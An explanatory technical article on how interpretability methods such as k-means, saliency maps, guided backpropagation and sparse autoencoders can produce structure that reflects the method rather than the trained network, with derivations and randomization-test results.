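# Method Artifacts Mistaken for Model Structure, from Guided Backpropagation to Sparse Autoencoders

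## How an interpretability method can add structure of its own

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Its methods reduce the millions or billions of numbers inside a network to something a person can read, such as a heat map over a photograph or a catalogue of concepts. Every method is an algorithm with built-in assumptions, and those assumptions produce some of the patterns a reader sees in the result. These patterns can look orderly and meaningful, and researchers have more than once mistaken them for structure in the network.

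Clustering can create the same problem without a neural network. The k-means algorithm divides data points into k groups, where the user chooses k. It places k centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Setting k to five produces five clusters, which is useful if the points form five clumps, but k-means will also divide points spread evenly over a square into five groups. A demonstration page for the Python library scikit-learn, *Comparing different clustering algorithms on toy datasets*, includes homogeneous data like this as a "null" case with no good clustering.

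Demidenko (2018), in *The next‐generation K‐means algorithm*, drew 100 points from a single round Gaussian cloud and ran k-means with k = 2. The plot shows two tidy groups side by side. To test whether the groups were real, Demidenko divided the points' total squared distance from their common mean by the squared distance that remained after clustering. Real clusters make this ratio large, but k-means raises it on any data, so Demidenko ran the same algorithm on many simulated clouds that had no clusters. Of these, 43.8% gave a larger ratio than the original points did, so the split was no stronger than k-means typically produces on data without clusters.

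Demidenko also explains why the groups appear. Minimizing the squared distances is equivalent to fitting k round Gaussian clouds of equal width to the data by maximum likelihood, so anyone who runs k-means assumes in advance that the data form such clouds.

### Four sources of what a method shows

A *method artifact* is structure in a method's output that comes from the method's design rather than from what the network learned. A method's output is rarely all artifact. In k-means, for example, the user chooses the number of clusters, but the positions of the centres depend on the data.

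Suppose a heat map over a photograph of a bird shows the bird's outline. The outline may come from the input data, since the photograph already contains it. It may also come from the network's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections chosen before training. Architecture alone can have a large effect. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which randomly initialized networks, trained on just one image, could remove noise or fill in missing regions. The outline may instead come from the trained weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which hold whatever the network learned about birds. Or a step in the interpretability method's own calculation may produce it.

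A reader of a saliency map usually wants to know what the trained weights contributed, but the map alone doesn't separate their contribution from those of the input and the method. The sources can also combine: if a method passes a photograph's outlines straight through to the map, the outlines come from the input, but they are also a method artifact because the method's design made them part of the explanation.

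### Gradients and saliency maps

These heat maps mostly explain *convolutional networks*, the standard design for image recognition for much of the 2010s. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so each filter produces a map of responses. The layer then usually applies a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. After many such layers, the network outputs a raw score, called the *class logit*, for each class it can recognize, such as "junco" or "fire truck".

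The *gradient* of a class logit with respect to the image tells how much the logit would change if each pixel changed slightly. For an image x and a logit S(x) it is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which has one value per input dimension and can therefore be displayed as a picture. Software computes it by backpropagation, working from the output back to the pixels one layer at a time. At each ReLU the backward signal passes if the unit was active on this image and stops if it was not. A picture that scores each input pixel by its supposed importance to the output is a *saliency map*, and the plain gradient is the simplest one.

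In a linear model the gradient is easy to trust. If S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), the weights themselves, and random weights would give a map of random noise. One convolutional filter is enough to complicate this. Adebayo and colleagues analyze a network that applies a single 3×3 filter w to a grey image, passes the responses through a ReLU and adds them all up. Away from the border, the gradient of the output y at pixel (i, j) is

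$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{pq}\; a_{i+p,\,j+q},$$

where each a is a switch, equal to 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient at a pixel thus depends on the image only through the nine switches around it. In a uniform patch of sky the switches all agree, so every pixel there gets the same value. Where the sky meets the bird the pattern of switches changes and so does the gradient, and the edge shows up in the map. None of this requires a trained filter. The image supplies the edge, and the combination of convolution and ReLU makes it visible.

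Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle holds for deep stacks of layers. They are right to be cautious, because in the larger networks they tested, the plain gradient map changed when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. The map from guided backpropagation, a variant that also deletes negative gradient values at each ReLU, stayed almost the same. So we can't tell from a sharp outline alone whether a map depends on training.

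### Features, directions and superposition

Saliency maps concern a network's input pixels, and researchers later began to study the numbers inside the network. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer represents it as a list of numbers, the *activation vector*. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model small enough to experiment on with little compute, the list has 768 entries. Researchers first hoped to interpret neurons one by one, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

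One proposed explanation begins with *features*, the properties of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". On this view each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

$$h \approx \sum_{i} f_i\, w_i,$$

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. The *superposition* hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than that, by letting the directions overlap.

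Overlap causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up some of the others. Interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and one number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears on 1% of inputs, the scheme fails on one input in 10,000 and recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

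Neurons that respond to several features do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Some properties may also need more than one direction. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle in a two-dimensional plane of activation space, though the interpretation of the circle is still disputed. Superposition is a hypothesis with good support in small models, where researchers choose the features themselves, but nobody has a list of the features in a large trained network.

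### Why researchers turned to sparse dictionaries

If features outnumber dimensions, the usual statistical tools can't find them all. Principal component analysis, for instance, returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. A *dictionary* with more directions than dimensions could hold all the features, but there are then generally many ways to write the same activation vector as a combination of dictionary directions. The usual way to choose among them is to prefer sparse combinations, which use few directions at a time. If the network's features really are sparse, this preference has a reasonable chance of picking out the right combination.

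The idea predates its use on language models. In the 1990s, neuroscientists applied *sparse coding* to natural images, using an algorithm that searches jointly for a dictionary D and a sparse code z for each data point, balancing reconstruction error against a penalty on z. Compressed sensing, a related field of mathematics, gives conditions under which a sparse code can be recovered exactly from few measurements. Those guarantees assume that the directions are known, but in a trained network both the dictionary and the codes have to be learned from the same data.

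### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, replaces the search for each code with a single pass through a small network. Researchers collect activation vectors from one place in the model they are studying and train the SAE to rebuild them. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

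The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets most entries of the result to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one *latent*. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds these up with a bias to form the reconstruction ĥ. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

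where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and S(z) is a cost for using too many latents, or using them too strongly. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions.

Most papers describe an SAE by its *dictionary size*, or width, which is the number of latents, and its *L0*, which is the average number of latents active on an input. A low L0 means high sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. As width increased, the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. In the largest SAE, fewer than one latent in 2,000 is active on a typical token.

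It would be natural to penalize L0 directly, but a count of nonzero entries gives no gradient to train on. Early SAEs instead use an *L1 penalty*, proportional to the sum of the latent activations. This penalty favors smaller activations even when the same latents fire, so the reconstruction comes out too weak. An SAE could also lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate, so researchers fix the length of those directions at one.

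Later designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to keep most latents inactive.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole training batch, so that L0 averages k but a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
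- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, below which the latent is inactive, and trains with a penalty on L0 through an approximate gradient.

Papers often call the units of an SAE "features", which assumes what an experiment should establish. Leask and colleagues instead use "latent" for something the SAE has learned, as distinct from a feature of the data. A feature, in the sense used above, is a property that the studied network represents, and a latent may or may not match one. The difference matters most for large dictionaries. One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever become active. Shi and colleagues point out that such widths describe the fitted dictionary and are not counts of the model's features.

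### Two kinds of method artifact

The known cases fall into two groups, and they call for different tests.

Some interpretability methods produce output that hardly depends on the trained network, and guided backpropagation is the standard example. Researchers can check for this by running the method again where there is nothing to find, much as Demidenko did with k-means. For a network, this means randomizing the weights or the training labels and comparing the results. If the saliency map barely changes, it cannot be evidence about what the network learned, even if it highlights the parts of the image that a person would consider important.

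In other cases the output does depend on the trained network, but it is one of several equally good descriptions, and the method determines which one the reader sees. Take a network with two perpendicular feature directions, w₁ and w₂, where the second feature appears only together with the first. If each feature is either fully present or absent, the activation vector can be 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with the directions w₁ and w₂ reconstructs all three vectors exactly, and so does one with the directions w₁ and w₁ + w₂. The second dictionary needs only one active latent for the combined vector, while the first needs two, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. Shi and colleagues restate a continuous version of this example from Chanin and colleagues, in which the reconstruction stays perfect and only the penalty changes. An analyst could not tell from the reconstruction error which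 dictionary matches the network's own features.

A preference for some answers over others that fit the data equally well is an *inductive bias*. Every method needs one here, because the data don't determine a single answer. But the bias can also favour an answer that is plainly wrong about how the data arose. In a test by Makelov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, the data came from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two, for every sparsity weight up to about 7. K-means has the same problem. Adding clusters can lower its error, down to zero when every point has its own, so the user has to fix k in advance. The sparsity penalty does not prevent this in a dictionary, because it penalises active latents and not the number of latents available. A larger dictionary may therefore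 replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*, even if the network does not make the finer distinctions.

The choice of σ adds its own bias. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions* that a latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. One such latent can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. It therefore cannot cleanly pick out a concept that is present when the activation vector has medium length and absent when the vector is very short or very long. TopK latents compete with one another, so their boundaries are more flexible, but every input gets the same number of active latents whether its concepts occupy one dimension or several. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different SAEs can expose different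 concepts in the same activations and are not interchangeable. They connect this to an earlier result on disentanglement, the attempt to learn separate factors of variation from unlabeled data. According to that result, a method recovers the right factors only if its built-in assumptions match the structure of the data.

Randomizing the network is a weak test for artifacts of this sort. An SAE trained on a randomized network may well look different, but that would show only that the original latents depend somehow on the network's training. The network could still be using some other set of latents that reconstructs its activations just as well. To find out, researchers have to keep the network fixed and vary the method, for example by changing the dictionary size, or use artificial data whose features they chose themselves.

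With artificial data, an SAE may merge two features that the researcher put in separately. Shi and colleagues argue that the merged latent is not necessarily an error, because a network may itself store correlated features together. If it does, the merged latent correctly describes the network, and the researcher's list of separate features does not match it.

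## Guided backpropagation and the recovery of the input image

Researchers can look directly at the first-layer filters of a convolutional network because each one is a small grid of colours. Filters in deeper layers act on the responses of earlier filters, so they are much harder to picture. To visualize them, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, fed in a photograph, picked one active unit in a deep layer, set every other activation in that layer to zero and projected the remaining one back to the pixels. They did this with a deconvolutional network, or *DeconvNet*, which reuses the original network's filters and needs no training of its own.

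DeconvNet has to reverse three operations at each layer. It reverses convolution by applying the same filters in flipped form. *Max-pooling*, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, has no exact inverse, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of each maximum, which they called a *switch*, and put the value back there. The third operation, the ReLU, makes activations non-negative. They wanted the reconstruction at each layer to be non-negative too, so they applied another ReLU to the signal on its way down.

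The extra ReLU has a large effect on the pictures. It came from DeconvNet. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the plain gradient as a saliency map, describes DeconvNet as an attempt to approximately reconstruct each layer's input from its output. A successful reconstruction would resemble the photograph.

### Why the pictures persuaded people

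Some of Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet pictures seemed to explain puzzling units. The photographs that most strongly activated one filter in the fifth layer had little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures showed grass, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the filter responded to grass in the background. They tested three photographs by sliding a grey square across them. When the square covered the region that appeared in the DeconvNet picture, the filter's activity dropped sharply, and they took this to validate their other pictures. The test supports the location of the region, but a grey square is too coarse to show whether the fine detail inside that region has anything to do with the filter.

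Guided backpropagation came a year later. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found that they could replace max-pooling with ordinary convolution with little or no loss of accuracy. Without max-pooling there were no switches, and DeconvNet no longer produced sharp, recognizable pictures from the higher layers. They therefore combined DeconvNet's ReLU rule with the one from ordinary backpropagation. They reasoned that negative values in the backward signal belong to neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study, so removing those values should leave the signal from neurons that raise it.

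The new pictures were very clean, whether or not the network used pooling. Springenberg and colleagues recommended the method for its "sharper visualizations of descriptive image regions", and they compared methods by looking at the pictures. They also noted that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

Other researchers soon used the method as evidence about what models attend to. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) applied it to a model that answers questions about photographs. They compared its maps with human maps for 1,374 pairs of questions and images, made by having people sharpen the parts of a blurred image that they needed to answer the question. The rank correlation with the human maps was 0.29 for guided backpropagation and 0.17 for a method that covers parts of the image and measures the change in the answer's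 probability. The correlation between different people's maps was 0.62. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the model may implicitly attend to relevant regions.

Their data allow a more mundane explanation. People who answer questions about a photograph tend to look at the objects in it, so any method that outlines objects will correlate with human attention, whatever the model does. The only control was a random map, which scored zero. An outline drawing made without the model would have been a more useful control.

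### Three rules for the same ReLU

Let z be the number that entered a ReLU when the network processed the image, and let R be the backward signal that now arrives from the layer above. The three methods pass on different values:

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[z>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{DeconvNet}} = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[z>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R,$$

where 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The four possible combinations of signs show the difference:

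| Forward input z | Signal from above R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The condition on z is the *forward ReLU*, and the condition on R is the *backward ReLU*. Guided backpropagation uses both. The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) points out that DeconvNet and the plain gradient treat convolution and max-pooling identically, so they differ only in how they handle the ReLU.

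Guided backpropagation does not produce random noise when a network's weights are random. It should if a backward pass displays the network's weights, which was a common justification for all three methods. The justification assumed that a network is roughly linear near any given image. In an exactly linear model, the three methods agree because there are no ReLUs.

### How a random network returns the photograph

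Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why. They started with a network of three layers, counting the image itself as the first. N convolutional filters with ReLUs form the second layer, and a fully connected layer turns their responses into class logits. If uⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter and vᵢⱼ the weight that connects filter i at patch j to the chosen class, the logit is

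$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} v_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot u_j).$$

On the way back, the signal that reaches each ReLU is just the output weight vᵢⱼ. Guided backpropagation deletes it if it is negative, or if the filter was inactive on that patch, and otherwise multiplies it by the filter. The contribution to patch j is therefore

$$G_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_{ij},0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot u_j>0]\;w_i .$$

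The method puts each contribution back at its patch's position, adds the overlaps and rescales the result.

Suppose every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c, so the network has learned nothing. The output weights average zero before the backward ReLU. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which raises the average to c/√(2π), or about 0.40c. Since no negative weights remain, the contributions of different filters no longer cancel.

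The forward ReLU does something similar to the filters. Think of each filter as a sum of two parts, one along the direction of the patch and one perpendicular to it. Only the part along the patch affects whether the filter is active. The perpendicular parts point in all directions equally and average to zero, while the parts along the patch survive only when they are positive. Counting each inactive filter as zero, the average is

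$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w\cdot u>0]\,w\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The output weights and the filters are independent, so the two averages multiply, and for a large number of filters

$$G_j \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{u_j}{\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

Guided backpropagation returns a rescaled copy of each input patch. The result does not depend on the chosen class, because the random output weights have the same average for every class.

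### A patch of two pixels

For example, a patch with pixel values (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The filter (1, −0.5) has a dot product of 1 with the patch, so it is active and stays in the sum. The filter (−1, 0.5) has a dot product of −1 and drops out.

With c = 1, the average filter after the forward ReLU is 0.40 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.24, 0.32). Multiplying by the average output weight after the backward ReLU, again 0.40, gives about (0.095, 0.127) per filter. A thousand filters add up to roughly (95, 127), with a random error of about 15 in each number. The two pixels are in the ratio 3 to 4, as in the photograph.

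The plain gradient keeps the same filters, which still point towards the patch on average. But it multiplies them by output weights of both signs, so about half of them enter the sum with a negative sign. The expected total is (0, 0), with a random error of about 22 in each pixel. One set of random weights might give (−15, 20) and another (25, 8), and neither is related to (3, 4). Adding filters would not help, because the error grows with the square root of N while the expected total stays at zero. In guided backpropagation the error also grows with the square root of N, but the copy of the patch grows with N and eventually dominates.

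In this small network, DeconvNet applies the backward ReLU but not the forward one. Its output weights are therefore all non-negative, but it includes filters that point away from the patch as well as those that point towards it. These filters average to zero, so DeconvNet also returns noise, and recovering the patch requires both ReLUs.

### What happens to the patch's length

Nie and colleagues state their theorem as sᴳᴮᴾ(x) ≈ x, meaning that guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image. The proof in their appendix needs the extra assumption that every patch in the image has the same length. The formula divides each patch by its length, so the patches (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) all make the same contribution, and the contributions add up to a copy of the image only under that assumption.

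Patches in real photographs differ in length, and a row of six pixels can show the effect. Its values are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, a dark area next to a bright one, and its patches are the pairs of neighbouring pixels. Dividing each pair by its length and adding the overlaps gives the four middle pixels the values 1.41, 1.02, 1.66 and 1.41. The dark and bright areas come out equally bright, with a dark line beside a light one at the boundary. Software usually subtracts the average colour from an image before the network receives it, so areas on opposite sides of the average would still differ. Among areas on the same side, the formula with random filters evens out brightness and keeps the contours.

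### Small filters and many of them

The number of filters N needed for a good copy grows in proportion to d, the number of values each filter covers. This is because the copy in Gⱼ has length Nc²/2π, while the random error has length roughly c²√(dN)/2. Nie and colleagues estimate that for filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which cover 27 values, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error for a patch below 0.1. This is an upper bound for an accurate copy, and their experiments show that a recognizable picture takes fewer. Convolutional networks need relatively few filters because each filter covers a small patch.

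A fully connected network is the natural comparison because each of its hidden units receives the whole image. Nie and colleagues tested both kinds of network, with random weights, on a 224 × 224 photograph of a tabby cat. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and the fully connected one had 4,096 hidden units. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat from the convolutional network and noise from the fully connected one. In the fully connected network, the "patch" is the whole image, which has 150,528 values, so by the arithmetic above the random error should be about 19 times as large as the copy.

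They then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected network and raised its number of hidden units to 70,000. The result was still worse than that of a convolutional network with only 64 filters. So the architecture alone strongly affects whether the picture is readable.

The plain gradient and DeconvNet produced noise in both random networks, as the theory predicts. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the convolutional network, DeconvNet's output showed the cat. Max-pooling keeps the largest response in each window, which is usually positive. DeconvNet sends values back only to the positions of those responses, so it mostly selects filters that had a positive dot product with their patches. The pooling switches therefore do much of the filtering that the forward ReLU mask, which DeconvNet omits, would otherwise do.

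They are an imperfect substitute because pooling picks one response from each window even when all are zero, and discards all but the largest when several are positive. Extra filters do not remove these errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that the errors may cause the odd, texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's pictures.

Depth makes little difference in a random network. Nie and colleagues argue that when the layers are wide, the backward signal reaching the first layer behaves approximately like a set of independent, zero-mean Gaussian numbers. These numbers can replace the output weights in the derivation for the small network, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. They checked this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, using random weights. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the cat in fine detail, while the plain gradient produced noise. The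 pictures from a random ResNet-50, another classifier, were similar but had a grid-like texture. They conjecture that the network's shortcut connections between layers cause this texture.

### From a copy to an edge drawing

The theorem does not apply directly to trained filters, because they are not random. Many filters in the first layer of a trained network respond to edges. A patch of plain sky has no edge, so few filters respond to it, and the forward ReLU blocks most of the signal that would otherwise pass back to it. Nie and colleagues call the set of patches that activate no filter a "dead zone". Later convolutional layers block further kinds of patch. The result is a partial recovery of the image that keeps edges, loses flat areas, and looks much like a pencil drawing of the object.

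When applied to a random network, guided backpropagation recovers the whole photograph, which nobody would mistake for an explanation. Training the network removes a good part of the background from the result, so the picture seems to show what matters. This accounts for much of the method's appeal.

The selection does depend on what the network learned, but Nie and colleagues argue that it hardly depends on the class. They compared the weights leading into two randomly chosen neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found nearly identical distributions, and inferred that a backward pass from any neuron in that layer gives nearly the same picture. Each class logit weights those neurons differently, but a weighted average of nearly identical pictures is nearly the same picture whatever the weights. The inference from weight distributions to pictures is loose, because two neurons can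 have the same distribution of weights but very different weights on any particular input, so the conclusion rests on their experiments with the trained network.

In the largest of these, they took 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes. For each image, they chose two class logits at random and measured the distance between their maps. On average, the distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in the trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. Maps that explain different classes should differ, but a difference alone does not show that they explain those classes. The random network had learned nothing about any class, and its gradient maps still differed because they were different samples of noise.

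In another experiment, Nie and colleagues used a standard adversarial attack to alter a panda photograph very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the pictures from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same and still showed a panda. This was a single example, but it is hard to see how nearly the same picture could explain both classifications.

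To find out which layers affect the visualization, they also built versions of VGG-16 with trained weights in some layers and random weights in others. In one series, they loaded the trained weights from the bottom up and left the later layers random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more of the background disappeared. Once they had reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading the rest, including the fully connected layers that produce the classification, made almost no difference.

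In a second series, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. Randomizing the first convolutional layer blurred the map. Randomizing a middle layer left it sharp but brought back much of the background, and randomizing one near the top of the convolutional stack had little visible effect. Training thus does affect the map, mostly through the early filters. Explaining why the network chose one class over another requires the later layers, which barely affect the map.

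### Little dependence on the chosen neuron

DeconvNet was designed to show what an individual neuron responds to, and guided backpropagation was later used for the same purpose. *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) tested whether the methods do this, two years before Nie and colleagues published their theory. Mahendran and Vedaldi distinguished two inputs to any backward pass, the choice of neuron and what the forward pass recorded about the photograph. They call this record the *bottleneck information*. It consists of the pooling switches and the ReLU masks, which mark the units that were active.

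If the picture describes the neuron, it should change when a different neuron is chosen and the record stays fixed. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, with a photograph of a house. They ran the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started from a deep layer. This held for DeconvNet and for their own combined method, which is very close to guided backpropagation.

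The usual way of presenting such pictures hides the problem. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for the photographs that activated a filter most strongly, then ran DeconvNet on them. As Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, a photograph chosen this way already represents the neuron before any backward pass begins. If the resulting pictures all show dog faces, the reason may be only that the search selected nine photographs of dogs.

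A record of which units were on can preserve much of a photograph, even without the units' strengths. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare it to the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. An image keeps its visible edges even when the waves' strengths are replaced with random numbers, as long as their positions are right. The researchers also trained separate networks to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's internal activity and different parts of the record. Using the switches and masks together gave an error 15% lower than using the switches alone and 46% lower than using the masks alone.

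Mahendran and Vedaldi also saw little change in the plain gradient maps when they switched neurons, whereas Nie and colleagues measured large distances between the gradient maps for different classes. These results appear to conflict, but the two groups looked at different aspects of the maps. A gradient map looks like a fuzzy cloud of dots, and the cloud could stay on the same object while the values of individual pixels change a great deal. If so, the plain gradient is more sensitive to the class than guided backpropagation is, but a person looking at the map may not be able to tell.

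The pictures still contain some information about the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them, with a standard segmentation program, to cut out the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. With AlexNet, the regions from their guided-style method overlapped the correct ones by 56%, compared with 57% for the plain gradient, 48% for DeconvNet and 46% for a blob that was the same for every photograph. So the masks of a trained network carry information about where the foreground object is, even for kinds of object that were not among its training classes. But the pictures contain little information about any particular neuron, and the sharper ones were no better at locating the object than the fuzzy ones.

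### Why the later layers stop mattering

Adebayo and colleagues also found, by randomizing trained networks layer by layer, that guided backpropagation maps depend little on the later layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a modified backward rule that fails this kind of randomization test. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied what happens to information from the later layers during the backward pass, in a family of methods that replace the gradient with another backward rule.

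A backward pass multiplies the signal by one matrix per layer. Some of these methods, including a common form of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, use only matrices without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can therefore change only the overall scale of the signal that reaches the pixels, and software removes that scale before displaying the map.

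A small matrix already shows the effect:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) could stand for two different classes. They are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is 0. Multiplying them by A once gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.80. The similarity rises to 0.976 after a second multiplication and 0.997 after a third. Every entry of A is positive, so each step mixes the signals and cannot subtract what they share.

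This proof does not cover guided backpropagation. Its matrices contain negative weights, and it instead sets negative values in the signal to zero, which makes the backward step nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues leave the theory of that case to Nie and colleagues. Removing negative values still makes different signals more similar. Two random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, but setting their negative entries to zero raises their cosine similarity to about 1/π, or 0.32. After another wide random layer and another removal of negative values, it is about 0.49.

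Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence in trained networks. They replaced the backward signal at a late layer with each of two random vectors, continued the backward pass from each and compared the results at every layer below. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, using five random vectors for each. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Once the signals are this similar, the signal at the late layer has almost no effect on the map.

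The same split appeared when they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

DeepLIFT, one method in the family, modifies the backward rule but did not converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately and lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence that losing negative contributions causes the convergence. Springenberg and colleagues had removed them on purpose to get a clearer picture of the evidence in favour of a unit, but evidence against a class helps distinguish it from other classes.

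Sixt and colleagues also suggest two reasons why so few users noticed. Users have no correct map to compare with, so when an explanation looks unreasonable, it is easy to blame the network rather than the method. The standard test photographs also mostly show a single object, so a map that outlines it looks right for whichever class the user asks about.

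## Guided backpropagation, edge detectors and the randomization tests

Adebayo and colleagues had no correct map to check against, so they compared a method's output on a trained network with its output on a network that had not learned the task. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and in the other they trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels.

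### Randomizing the weights

The main test used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomized it in 17 stages, starting at the class logits and working down one block of layers at a time until no trained weights remained. At each stage they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original. They also randomized single layers and left the others trained. They repeated the tests on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

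They used four measures of similarity:

- The Spearman rank correlation compares how the two maps order the pixels, from lowest score to highest.
- A second version of it ignores the signs of the scores.
- Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the maps within small windows.
- The last measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

As a check, they compared 50 real gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures came out very close to zero.

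Two of the methods they tested were *GradCAM* and *Guided GradCAM*. GradCAM averages the gradient of the class logit over each filter's response map in the last convolutional layer. It then sums the response maps, weighted by these averages, and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that heat map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

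The plain gradient map changed as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the GradCAM map changed too. The guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so its failure is hardly a separate finding. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with random weights.

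GradCAM passed the randomization tests less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Its SSIM scores for Inception v3 were the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation, so by that measure it was just as insensitive.

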